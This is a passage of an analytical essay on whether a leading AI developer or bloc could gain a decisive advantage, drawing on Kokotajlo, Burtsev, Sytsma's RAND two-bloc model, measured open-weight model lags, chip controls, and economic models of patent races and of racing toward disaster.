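How long a monopoly lasts depends on how fast its knowledge leaks to rivals. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that leaks and spying would not speed up along with research, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, yet it built its first bomb four years after the United States did. England, by contrast, failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo argues that England's task was harder because a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project, and because England had to keep its secrets for decades.

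Automated research would strengthen Kokotajlo's argument. A laboratory whose AI systems do the research needs few people who understand the latest methods, so few could publish them, sell them or take them to a new employer, and spies would have nobody to recruit if no human knew the secret. But theft is only one way knowledge spreads, and ordinary sales and publications may well matter more. A project that sells and publishes nothing needs patient backers, although Kokotajlo thought investors, a parent company or a government could support one for about five years.

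The speed of copying also depends on how good the followers' AI is. Suppose unaided engineers need T years to copy a product, AI lets the follower copy it F times faster, and the leader progresses at S times the normal pace. By the time the copy is ready, the leader has moved ahead by S·T/F years of normal progress. If T is 1 and S is 100, the leader moves ahead by 100 years when the follower has no AI, 10 years when F is 10, and 1 year when F is 100. A follower stays close if it can buy the leader's best models or get nearly equal ones elsewhere, but if it has only much weaker AI, its copies are obsolete before they are finished.

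Public research also works against the leader, and Kokotajlo corrected his earlier argument to account for this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If a project gets 90% of the discoveries it uses from public research, keeping a three-year lead as general progress speeds up would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

### Laboratories that feed one another's progress

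Knowledge can also flow back to the leader. Burtsev models a network of laboratories, companies or countries in which one competitor's improvements raise the research productivity of the others. In his matrix K, the entry in row i and column j is the boost that an improvement at laboratory j gives to later research at laboratory i, divided by the rate at which research at i gets harder. Each diagonal entry describes a laboratory's feedback on itself and corresponds to his threshold number for a single competitor, so a laboratory with a value below 1 cannot sustain acceleration alone.

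For the network as a whole, the corresponding number is the largest eigenvalue of K. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a particular pattern of inputs without changing their proportions. Take two laboratories that each have a self-feedback of 0.8 and a transfer of 0.3 to the other:

K = | 0.8  0.3 |
    | 0.3  0.8 |

If both improve by one unit, each gets 0.8 from its own improvement and 0.3 from the other's, or 1.1 in total. This is the larger eigenvalue, and because it exceeds 1, the two accelerate together although neither could alone. The difference between the two is multiplied by the other eigenvalue, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so it halves every cycle.

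The next table follows a one-unit improvement that occurs only at laboratory A. It simplifies Burtsev's continuous equations by multiplying by the matrix once per development cycle.

| Cycle | Gain at A | Gain at B | Gain at A without any transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.11 |

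A loses its exclusive advantage within a few cycles but ends up with a larger gain than it could have had alone. If A blocks the exchange, so that transfer falls to 0.1 in both directions, the largest eigenvalue drops to 0.9 and A stops accelerating too. Copying in only one direction doesn't produce joint acceleration either. With these values of self-feedback, the largest eigenvalue is 0.8 plus the square root of the product of the two transfers, so it is only 0.8 if A learns nothing from B.

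Sharing does not always close the gap. Suppose A's self-feedback is 1.2, enough to accelerate in isolation, while B's is still 0.8 and transfer is 0.3 each way. The largest eigenvalue is then 1.36, so both laboratories accelerate, but B's gain settles at about 54% of A's and the gap keeps growing. When transfer is equal in both directions, the follower draws level only if its self-feedback matches the leader's.

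Burtsev also simulates larger networks. In the previous section's example of three closed laboratories, the first one takes 10.4 years to get halfway to the research frontier and another 6.1 years to get 80% of the way. An open network with 20% less research effort but strong transfer takes 9.75 years and then another 2.8. A third network, representing rival blocs that put in 20% more effort than the closed laboratories but learn from one another slowly, takes 9.0 years and then another 4.5. He chose all the parameters for illustration, and nobody has yet measured how strong transfer between real laboratories is.

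### How far behind followers are

The lag of followers is easier to measure. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, are a useful indicator because the best of them come from Chinese companies trying to catch up with American developers of closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out.

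Other measurements give similar lags. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January, about the gap in capability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated three months. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

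All these figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The lag behind the leaders' best systems could therefore be longer.

A lag of 93 days is a modest disadvantage at the current pace. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every 131 days, the leader can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as its followers can. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at 93 days, the leader could handle tasks nearly 140 times as long. To prevent this, followers would have to copy faster, and the overall estimates since 2025 do not show the lag shrinking.

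### Closing the channels

Followers have stayed close partly through distillation, or training a model on a more capable model's answers. Reuters (2026), in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Distillation is legal and common in other countries too. It spares followers some of the expensive work of discovery, which weakens the effect of chip controls.

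Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, counts smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented in data centers outside China as the other two channels. A U.S. rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts renting by requiring data centers abroad to get a license for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing chip restrictions.

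OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites anonymous sources saying these safeguards helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Z.AI had planned to release it in November, but the chip rule could delay it until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

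Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and a model's lag grows by a day every day until its successor appears. If every release starts two months behind, a six-month interval gives an average lag of five months and a twelve-month interval gives eight. These averages assume no other follower releases a better model in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, similarly estimates that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

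The November measures partly test Davidson's condition that a leader must deliberately block diffusion. In Burtsev's model, safeguards against distillation reduce the transfer from leader to follower, while a shortage of chips mainly slows the follower's own research. Followers can respond to both. In November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says can match models about three to four times its size because of a new design. Parekh describes Huawei, which makes its own AI chips, as increasingly central to China's remaining chip supply.

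## A model of two blocs with several feedback loops

A follower country can keep up in the quality of its AI models and still fall behind in income. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, yet the gap between the two countries' best models was closing quickly. In a RAND report published in February 2026, Sytsma models technology, use and hardware together, so that a lead in one can contribute to a lead in another. He points out that efficiency gains like those behind DeepSeek's R1 do not necessarily close the gap in how widely each country uses AI, and certainly not the gap in infrastructure.

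For a widening gap to count as a decisive economic advantage, Sytsma also requires that no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. His mathematical definition is weaker, requiring only that some combination of gaps keeps growing after the leader's head start has ended. A head start by itself is a first-mover advantage, and even a large one may fade. A decisive economic advantage is also not necessarily a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

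### Four gaps

Each bloc's output per person is

y = k^α · [X·(1 + ηa)]^(1−α)

Here k is capital per person, X is the quality of the bloc's technology, a is the amount of AI labor per human worker, and η is the productivity of a unit of AI labor relative to a human. Capital's share of income, α, is 0.3. The model adds human and AI labor together, so AI can replace people in any task.

Sytsma measures every gap as a difference in logarithms between leader and follower. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 1.61 five times and 4.61 a hundred times. The technology gap Δx compares the two values of X, the deployment gap Δz compares the two values of 1 + ηa, and the capital gap Δκ compares the two values of k. Together they give the income gap:

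Δy = α·Δκ + (1−α)·(Δx + Δz)

A fourth gap, Δh, compares the hardware available to run AI, such as chips, data centers and power supply. It affects income only by limiting deployment.

Suppose the leader's technology becomes twice as good as the follower's and nothing else differs. The leader's income per person is at first 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times the follower's. Higher productivity then attracts investment, and once capital has fully adjusted, the leader is twice as rich. Sytsma runs the model with both instant and slow adjustment. In the slow version, with capital depreciating at 10% a year, half of the adjustment takes about ten years.

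These gaps are in income per person, so a bloc's share of total income also depends on its population. If the leader has a quarter of the follower's population, a fivefold gap gives the leader 56% of the two blocs' combined income, and a hundredfold gap gives it 96%.

### Three equations

The technology, deployment and hardware gaps change as follows:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

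dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Coefficient | What it describes | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, per year | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How the deployment gap changes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How the hardware gap changes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
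| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ means the gap tends to close. If λx is −0.14, copying by the follower halves the technology gap every five years. Imitation and saturated markets tend to narrow the deployment gap, and the follower's investment tends to narrow the hardware gap. Only λx can be positive, which would mean that better technology helps the leader improve faster than the follower can copy.

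Once the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead, the term with τ limits learning to what comes from deployment that the hardware supports. The term compares leads, not absolute amounts, so a leader can count as short of hardware even if both blocs have idle chips.

Some of these ranges have an empirical basis. Sytsma based the range of λz on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of users, and the range of λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centers. The range of μ corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of national output on AI infrastructure, from roughly today's level to a wartime effort. He found no precedent for β or ρ and used the whole interval from 0 to 1 for both.

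### Three ways for a gap to widen

Once the head start is over, φ, ξ and ψ are zero and the outcome depends on the other coefficients. The simplest way for the blocs to diverge is for λx to be positive, since the technology gap then grows in proportion to e^(λx·t) even if the leader learns nothing from wider use of AI. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. Research returns above 1, the threshold for a single developer, are not enough on their own to make λx positive, because λx also includes the follower's copying.

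The second route needs no self-improving AI. Suppose λx and λz are both negative and hardware is ample. To keep its technology gap from closing, the leader needs a deployment gap large enough for learning to offset copying:

β·Δz = −λx·Δx, so the leader needs Δz = (−λx/β)·Δx

The technology gap also supports a deployment gap of a certain size, because better AI gets wider use:

ρ·Δx = −λz·Δz, so the technology supports Δz = (ρ/−λz)·Δx

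If the technology gap supports more deployment than it needs, both gaps widen. This happens when

βρ > λx·λz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It can overcome diffusion in both technology and deployment if learning and adoption are strong enough.

The third route applies when hardware is scarce. Deployment can then lead only as far as hardware does, so Δh replaces Δz in the technology equation. With fast capital, the income gap is Δx + Δh, and the hardware equation becomes

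dΔh/dt = μ·Δx + (λh + μ)·Δh

The leader still needs a lead of (−λx/β)·Δx, now in hardware, and its income supports one of μ/−(λh + μ)·Δx. The gap therefore widens when

βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

In this model, the leader spends its higher income on data centers, learns from running more AI in them, and so earns even more. A hardware shortage slows the leader but can also protect it, because a poorer follower takes longer to build the hardware it lacks. The same inequality holds if capital adjusts slowly, which delays the divergence but does not prevent it.

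### A gap that is almost stable

Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of values. In one, which he calls the stable gap, all three λ coefficients are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

With ample hardware, βρ is 0.08 and λx·λz is only 0.0225, so the logarithmic gap would widen, by about 13% a year. But the deployment lead approaches 1.4 times the technology lead, while the hardware lead approaches only 0.4 times. The leader soon has more uses for AI than its hardware can support, and this shortage slows the growth of its lead.

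With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.01, less than the 0.015 on the other side of the inequality, so the gap closes. But it takes about 32 years to halve, and it barely changes over the twenty years of Sytsma's simulations.

The example also lies close to the threshold. If β and μ both rise by a fifth, the two sides become 0.0144 and 0.0135, and the gap widens instead. The leader then has a decisive economic advantage by the mathematical definition, which doesn't depend on how fast the gap widens. Its logarithmic lead would take almost 190 years to double, which may be too slow to matter.

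Another of his examples is meant to show that dominance does not require self-improving AI. On its own, each of the three gaps would halve in about three and a half years, but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. Even with scarce hardware, βμ is therefore 0.09, which exceeds the threshold of 0.02, and the logarithmic gap doubles every four and a half years. This result requires feedback near the top of the ranges he considered.

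### What 4,000 simulations found

Because so many of the coefficients are uncertain, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with coefficients drawn at random. He drew each one independently, with every value in its range equally likely. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster throughout. If a leader that rich put 10% of its income into hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income on hardware each year.

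| Head start | Gap closes (fast capital) | Gap closes (slow capital) | 100-fold gap by year 20 (fast capital) | 100-fold gap by year 20 (slow capital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

The gap closed in about 20% of runs, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start did not make divergence more common, but more runs reached the hundredfold mark because the leader had a larger gap to build on. Even the shortest head start was often enough to reach that mark, although in an average draw, a three-month head start puts the leader's technology only about 13% ahead by the time the head start begins to fade.

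In the remaining runs, about 28% of the total, the gap was widening but had not reached a hundredfold after 20 years. The leader in these runs had a decisive economic advantage by the mathematical definition, but its income by then was on average only 1.3 times its rival's, according to a footnote.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a λx above 0. The hardware loop caused the gap in 80 of the others, and the development flywheel caused it in only 2. The flywheel rarely causes such a gap alone because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it, though some runs with it take only 3 years.

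These shares are not probabilities, because most of the divergence comes from the range chosen for λx. When λx is drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, it is positive in 62.5% of runs, and in all of those the gap must widen, because no combination of the other sampled values can offset it. Splitting the counts by the sign of λx makes them more useful. Of the roughly 2,500 runs that should have had a positive λx, 1,942 (78%) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the roughly 1,500 with a negative λx. Someone who puts the chance of self-reinforcement at 20% would then get an overall figure of about 20%, while a chance of 50% would give about 42%. Both figures still depend on the ranges for the other coefficients, two of which are not based on evidence.

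The upper limit of 0.50 is also open to question. Sytsma starts from estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025). In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they put the doubling time of recent software progress at about six months, or 1.4 logarithmic points a year, and thought automated research might make progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma assumes a fourfold speed-up, so the leader gains an extra 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 points a year. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying, which leaves about 0.53 points a year.

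The technology gap would grow by 0.53 points a year if only the leader had automated its research. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so a coefficient of 0.53 produces that growth only when the gap equals 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. If automation added a fixed 0.53 points a year, it would belong in the head-start term φ. The gap would then grow steadily while only the leader had automated research, and the follower could begin to close it after automating its own.

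The difference matters because the equations use logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the underlying ratio. With a λx of 0.25, a tenfold lead in technology becomes a hundredfold lead in 2.8 years and a ten-thousandfold lead in another 2.8. No real economy could sustain this for long. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* limits how far software can improve, so the acceleration in its model ends. Sytsma keeps λx constant for 20 years and describes his linear equations as a first approximation.

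### What a follower could do

Sytsma also asked whether a follower could still avoid a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. He took the runs that had ended in such a gap, paused each at the fivefold mark, changed some coefficients and continued the run to year 20.

He tried two policy packages, each at three strengths. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and the supplies it needs to build more. At medium strength, it reduces β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. Ecosystem containment is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access. At medium strength, it reduces β by 10% and ρ by 20%, and lowers λz by 0.02. The changes are half as large in the weak versions and 1.5 times as large in the strong versions.

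| Share of runs that avoided a 100-fold gap | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, λx above 0 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Containment, λx above 0 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Denial, λx below 0 | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, λx below 0 | 10% | 15% | 19% |

When technology was self-reinforcing, even strong denial usually delayed the hundredfold gap by only about a year. Without self-reinforcement, strong denial nearly always prevented the gap, and in the few runs where the gap still appeared, the delay averaged seven years. However, the results for a negative λx come from only about 80 runs.

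Strong denial does poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because its effect is small. It lowers λx by 0.06, so it makes λx negative only when λx starts below 0.06, which is 12% of the positive range. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would do much better in the same simulations. The results therefore don't establish how much a real policy could slow a leader's research.

Sytsma concludes that the timing of a follower's action may matter more than its force. In his simulations, strong denial that began early enough prevented a hundredfold gap in about 25% of the self-reinforcing cases, about twice as often as when it began once the gap was fivefold. When λx was negative, however, strong denial worked about equally well from any of the earlier starting points.

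A simplified case with only the technology gap shows where the benefit of acting early comes from. Suppose λx is 0.20 and a policy reduces it to 0.14. If the follower acts when the leader is twice as far ahead, the gap reaches a hundredfold 4.1 years later than it would without the policy. If the follower waits until the leader is five times as far ahead, the delay is only 2.3 years. The gap still widens in both cases because λx is still positive. In linear equations, acting early gives the follower more time and leaves a smaller gap, but the size of the gap doesn't affect whether a given policy can reverse its growth.

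The model assumes that the follower can always carry out either package, and at no cost. Existing chip controls work in the opposite direction, with the leader restricting the follower. A follower could deny the leader hardware only if it or its partners controlled something the leader could not do without.

The simulations also do not fully match the verbal definition of a decisive economic advantage, which is one that no feasible policy can reverse to restore the balance. Strong denial kept the final gap below fiftyfold in 86% of the cases without self-reinforcement. That is still far from balance, but it suggests that a follower might escape many of the gaps that count as decisive in the model. Sytsma does say in his conclusion that such an advantage need not be permanent.

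### Does catching up get easier or harder with distance?

With a constant negative λx, the pull of copying grows in proportion to the logarithmic gap. Sytsma notes that if the pull grew faster than this, divergence would be less common, and any gap that did diverge would level off at a very large but finite size, without the unlimited growth that produces the most extreme results.

Economists faced the same choice when they studied how poor countries adopt technology. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare two formulas for the growth a follower gains by copying, where A is productivity and c measures the follower's ability to learn:

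catch-up that strengthens: c·(A_leader/A_follower − 1)

catch-up that levels off: c·(1 − A_follower/A_leader)

The two formulas give almost the same result when the countries are close. As the leader pulls away, the value of the first formula grows without limit, while the value of the second never exceeds c. A follower may find it hard to use technology designed for a much more advanced economy.

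Suppose the leader's own research makes it grow 10 percentage points a year faster than the follower, and c is 0.05. Under the first formula, the leader ends up three times as productive as the follower, and both then grow at the same rate. A linear rule like Sytsma's, with a constant term of 0.10 and a λx of −0.05, gives a productivity ratio of 7.4. Under the second formula, copying can never offset more than half of the leader's advantage, so the ratio grows forever, even though nothing in the leader's technology is self-reinforcing.

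Benhabib and Spiegel tested the formulas on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 and found that the second fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States in productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

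Making catch-up depend on the size of the gap could limit the leader's advantage, as in the first formula, or let the leader pull away from a weak follower, as in the second. The countries that now compete in AI are far above any such threshold for schooling, but computing power might set a similar threshold if a follower needs it to reproduce the leader's work. A lag of about three months between public models is too short to show which formula applies, since the two differ only when the gap is large.

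### Human labor and other countries

The assumption that AI can replace people in every task strengthens the effect of deployment. In an appendix, Sytsma lets human and AI labor be imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution σ that measures how easily one replaces the other. He finds that this changes the size and timing of the income gap but doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage. He argues that when AI labor is already abundant, deployment affects output almost as much as it does under perfect substitution.

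This last point requires σ to be above 1. Suppose the follower has AI labor equivalent to 10 workers for every human and the leader has 100. In Sytsma's formula, the leader then has 9.2 times as much effective labor if AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, and 7.0 times as much if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, so that production requires both kinds of labor, the leader has only 1.09 times as much. Adding AI labor then has little effect because human labor is the bottleneck in both blocs. A lead in technology would still raise the leader's income, since Sytsma assumes that better technology raises the productivity of human and AI labor equally.

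His equations also describe only the differences between the blocs, so copying appears only as a loss for the leader. They would not capture the joint acceleration in Burtsev's networks, where transfers between rivals also speed up the leader.

Sytsma acknowledges that a model with two blocs leaves out third countries, alliances and the responses of institutions, and he does not present the results as calibrated forecasts. He argues that the possibility of a decisive advantage comes from several feedback loops working together and does not depend on any single assumption. That supports the existence of the two regimes but provides little evidence about how often each would occur. Third countries could change the outcome by financing one side's data centers or selling it chips. In the stable-gap example, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065 would turn a slowly closing gap into a slowly widening one.

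## Races to build the next system

In Sytsma's model, fixed coefficients set how fast each bloc builds, whether it is level with its rival or far behind. Real developers, by contrast, choose how much to spend on research, and one that expects to lose may spend nothing. Economists have modeled such decisions since the late 1970s, mostly to study patents. In 2026, several economists modeled AI developers whose research could also cause a disaster for everyone.

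### A race with one prize

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) describes the simplest case. Each firm picks a research budget once, a larger budget raises its chance of success in any month, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. When another firm enters, each firm spends less, but the discovery comes sooner because more firms are looking for it. Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) lists another of Loury's results, that for any given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society. Firms overspend because part of what each gains by winning is a prize that a rival would otherwise have won.

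Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that in Loury's model, and in a similar one by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success. A firm that has searched for five years without success is no closer than one that starts today with the same budget. The firm that spends more is more likely to win, but it never builds a lead, so its rival never has a reason to give up.

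Suppose a firm with research effort x succeeds at a rate proportional to x^m. Its chance of beating a rival with effort y is then

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

This is a contest function, a formula that turns rivals' efforts into their chances of winning or their shares of a prize. The exponent m is its decisiveness. With efforts of 60 and 40, the firm that makes the larger effort wins 60% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 3 and 98% if m is 10. With efforts of 51 and 49, it wins only 60% of the time even if m is 10.

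Decisiveness depends partly on how many separate discoveries a new system needs. Suppose the larger of two laboratories has a 60% chance of making each new discovery, and both keep their discoveries private. If one discovery wins the race, the larger laboratory wins 60% of the time. Its chance rises to 81% if the first laboratory to make ten discoveries wins, and to 98% if the first to make fifty wins, because luck averages out over many discoveries. These last two figures correspond to an m of about 3.6 and 9.5. If good tools need thousands of small insights, as Hanson argued, the laboratory with more resources should win more reliably, provided the insights don't leak.

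Automated research would probably raise m further, since an early discovery increases the effort a laboratory can put into the next one. Fast copying and easy switching to later models lower m. A chip shortage may also lower it, because the developer with the best model then cannot serve the whole market.

### When the follower gives up

In Fudenberg and colleagues' basic model, a firm's chance of success rises with the total time it has spent on research. A single firm would expect a profit, but two firms that stayed in until the discovery would each expect a loss. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other.

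The follower drops out at once, however small the leader's head start. The leader will be the first to gain enough experience to make staying in worthwhile even against a rival. The follower would still expect a loss at that point and would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start to save its money. It does so even if luck would have given it almost an even chance of winning, because it can never become the favorite.

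A follower stays in the race if it has some chance of jumping ahead, for example by making a lucky breakthrough partway. In a two-stage version of the model, a follower may finish the first stage before the leader does, and the former leader may then quit.

Secrecy also gives a follower a chance. In a third version, each firm can rest, take one step or sprint two steps in each round, and it sees its rival's move only after the round ends. A sprint costs more than twice as much as a single step. If the follower is two or more steps behind, it quits, and the leader slows to one step per round. If the firms are level and not too far from the finish, both sprint.

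When one firm leads by exactly one step, both firms do better if their moves are unpredictable. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a step costs 5 and a sprint 12, and the leader needs one more step while the follower needs two. If the leader always took the cheaper step, the follower could sprint and tie, but if it always sprinted, the follower would quit and the extra cost of sprinting would be wasted. In equilibrium (a set of plans in which neither firm gains by changing its own), the leader sprints 76% of the time and the follower quits 86% of the time. The leader wins about 98% of these races, compared with 50% if the firms were level.

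When competitors can observe each other's progress with almost no delay, even a one-step lead makes the follower quit. Christopher Harris and John Vickers also studied how falling behind discourages competitors, in papers from 1985 and 1987. In the 1987 paper, where progress is uncertain, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows.

In the basic model, a head start drives the follower out only if the prize is too small to cover both firms' costs. In the version with steps and sprints, a follower two steps behind quits even when firms that are level could both expect a profit, because a sprint would still leave it one step behind, where its expected profit is zero. AI developers that keep spending while a few months behind may expect more than one winner, or may hope to jump ahead.

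### Defending a lead or living off it

A firm that already sells the best product has an extra reason to win the next race. Suppose it earns $100 million a year as a monopolist. If a challenger made the next discovery, the two would share the market and each earn $35 million. Losing the race would reduce the incumbent's earnings by $65 million a year, while winning would earn the challenger only $35 million a year. If the highest spender is certain to win, the incumbent will outspend the challenger. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982 and concluded that monopolies tend to last.

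Gilbert and Newbery's conclusion depends on whether firms can sell patents. Salant (1982), in his *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if they can, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race, because it can sell the patent to the incumbent, for whom it is worth more. The monopoly may then continue even though the monopolist lost the race. An AI start-up that makes a breakthrough and sells itself to a large developer would have the same effect.

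Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found that when nobody knows who will succeed or when, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins less than half the time. Suppose a new product would earn $150 million a year and make the incumbent's present product, which earns $100 million a year, worthless. The challenger would gain $150 million a year by succeeding. The incumbent would gain only $50 million, and the sooner its own research succeeded, the sooner it would lose its old profits. Economists call the incumbent's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

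The replacement effect is probably weak in AI at present. A developer whose model will be matched by rivals within a few months has little future profit to lose by replacing it. The effect would be stronger for a developer whose lead had lasted long enough to bring in large, secure profits.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, finds little support for the idea that monopolies produce more new products, and some evidence that competitive markets do better. Large firms gain more from better production processes because they can apply each saving to more output. AI that automates a developer's own research resembles a better process, so it may favor developers with many chips even if new products come from smaller rivals.

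### Level rivals compete hardest

AI developers release one system after another, whereas a patent race ends with a single discovery. Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers (2001) model industries in which progress comes in steps and a follower must catch up with the leader before moving ahead.

Suppose two level firms earn 20 each, while a firm one step ahead earns 60 and its follower earns nothing. A step forward is worth 40 to a level firm but only 20 to a follower. If fiercer price competition drives the profits of level firms to zero, the step becomes worth 60 to a level firm. A follower then gains nothing right away by catching up, and its only reason to do so is the chance to lead later. Tougher competition therefore makes level rivals try harder but can discourage followers.

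Fiercer competition can make leads last longer. Consider a model with two firms in which neither can get more than one step ahead. When the firms are level, each pulls ahead at a rate of 0.3 a year, and a follower catches up at the same rate. The firms are then level a third of the time, and a lead lasts 3.3 years on average. If fiercer competition raises the rate for level firms to 0.5 and lowers the follower's rate to 0.2, the firms are level only a sixth of the time and a lead lasts five years on average. Even so, both firms have the same chance of taking the lead after each tie, so neither stays ahead permanently.

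Leading AI developers are close enough together that this model predicts intense effort. The lead could pass from one developer to another or drive followers out, depending on what a follower can still earn by catching up. Neither model can predict which will happen in AI without data on profits.

### How far rivals go when all could lose

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a slower pace if all their competitors slowed down too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how far two such firms would go. Each firm advances at the same speed until it stops, and stopping is permanent. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. The risk depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning.

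A firm compares this risk with the percentage by which a little more progress would raise its profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees the other stop, the more advanced firm always ends up between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the level of progress at which a monopolist would stop. The ceiling is the level at which a firm tied with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop. A firm can stop safely at the ceiling because its rival will see this and has no reason to go on alone.

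In one of their examples, a firm's share of the market depends on the difference between the two technology levels:

share of firm 1 = e^(γx₁) / (e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂))

Here γ measures how sensitive the market is to a lead, much as m does in the earlier contest function. The next table uses the values from one of the paper's illustrations, in which the risk starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each unit.

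| γ | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster on the way to the floor | Chance of disaster on the way to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36% | 94% |

When γ is 1 and everyone expects one particular firm to stop first, both firms go to the ceiling and, if they survive, share the market equally. When γ is above about 1.8, that firm stops early and ends up with a smaller share than its rival, which goes further.

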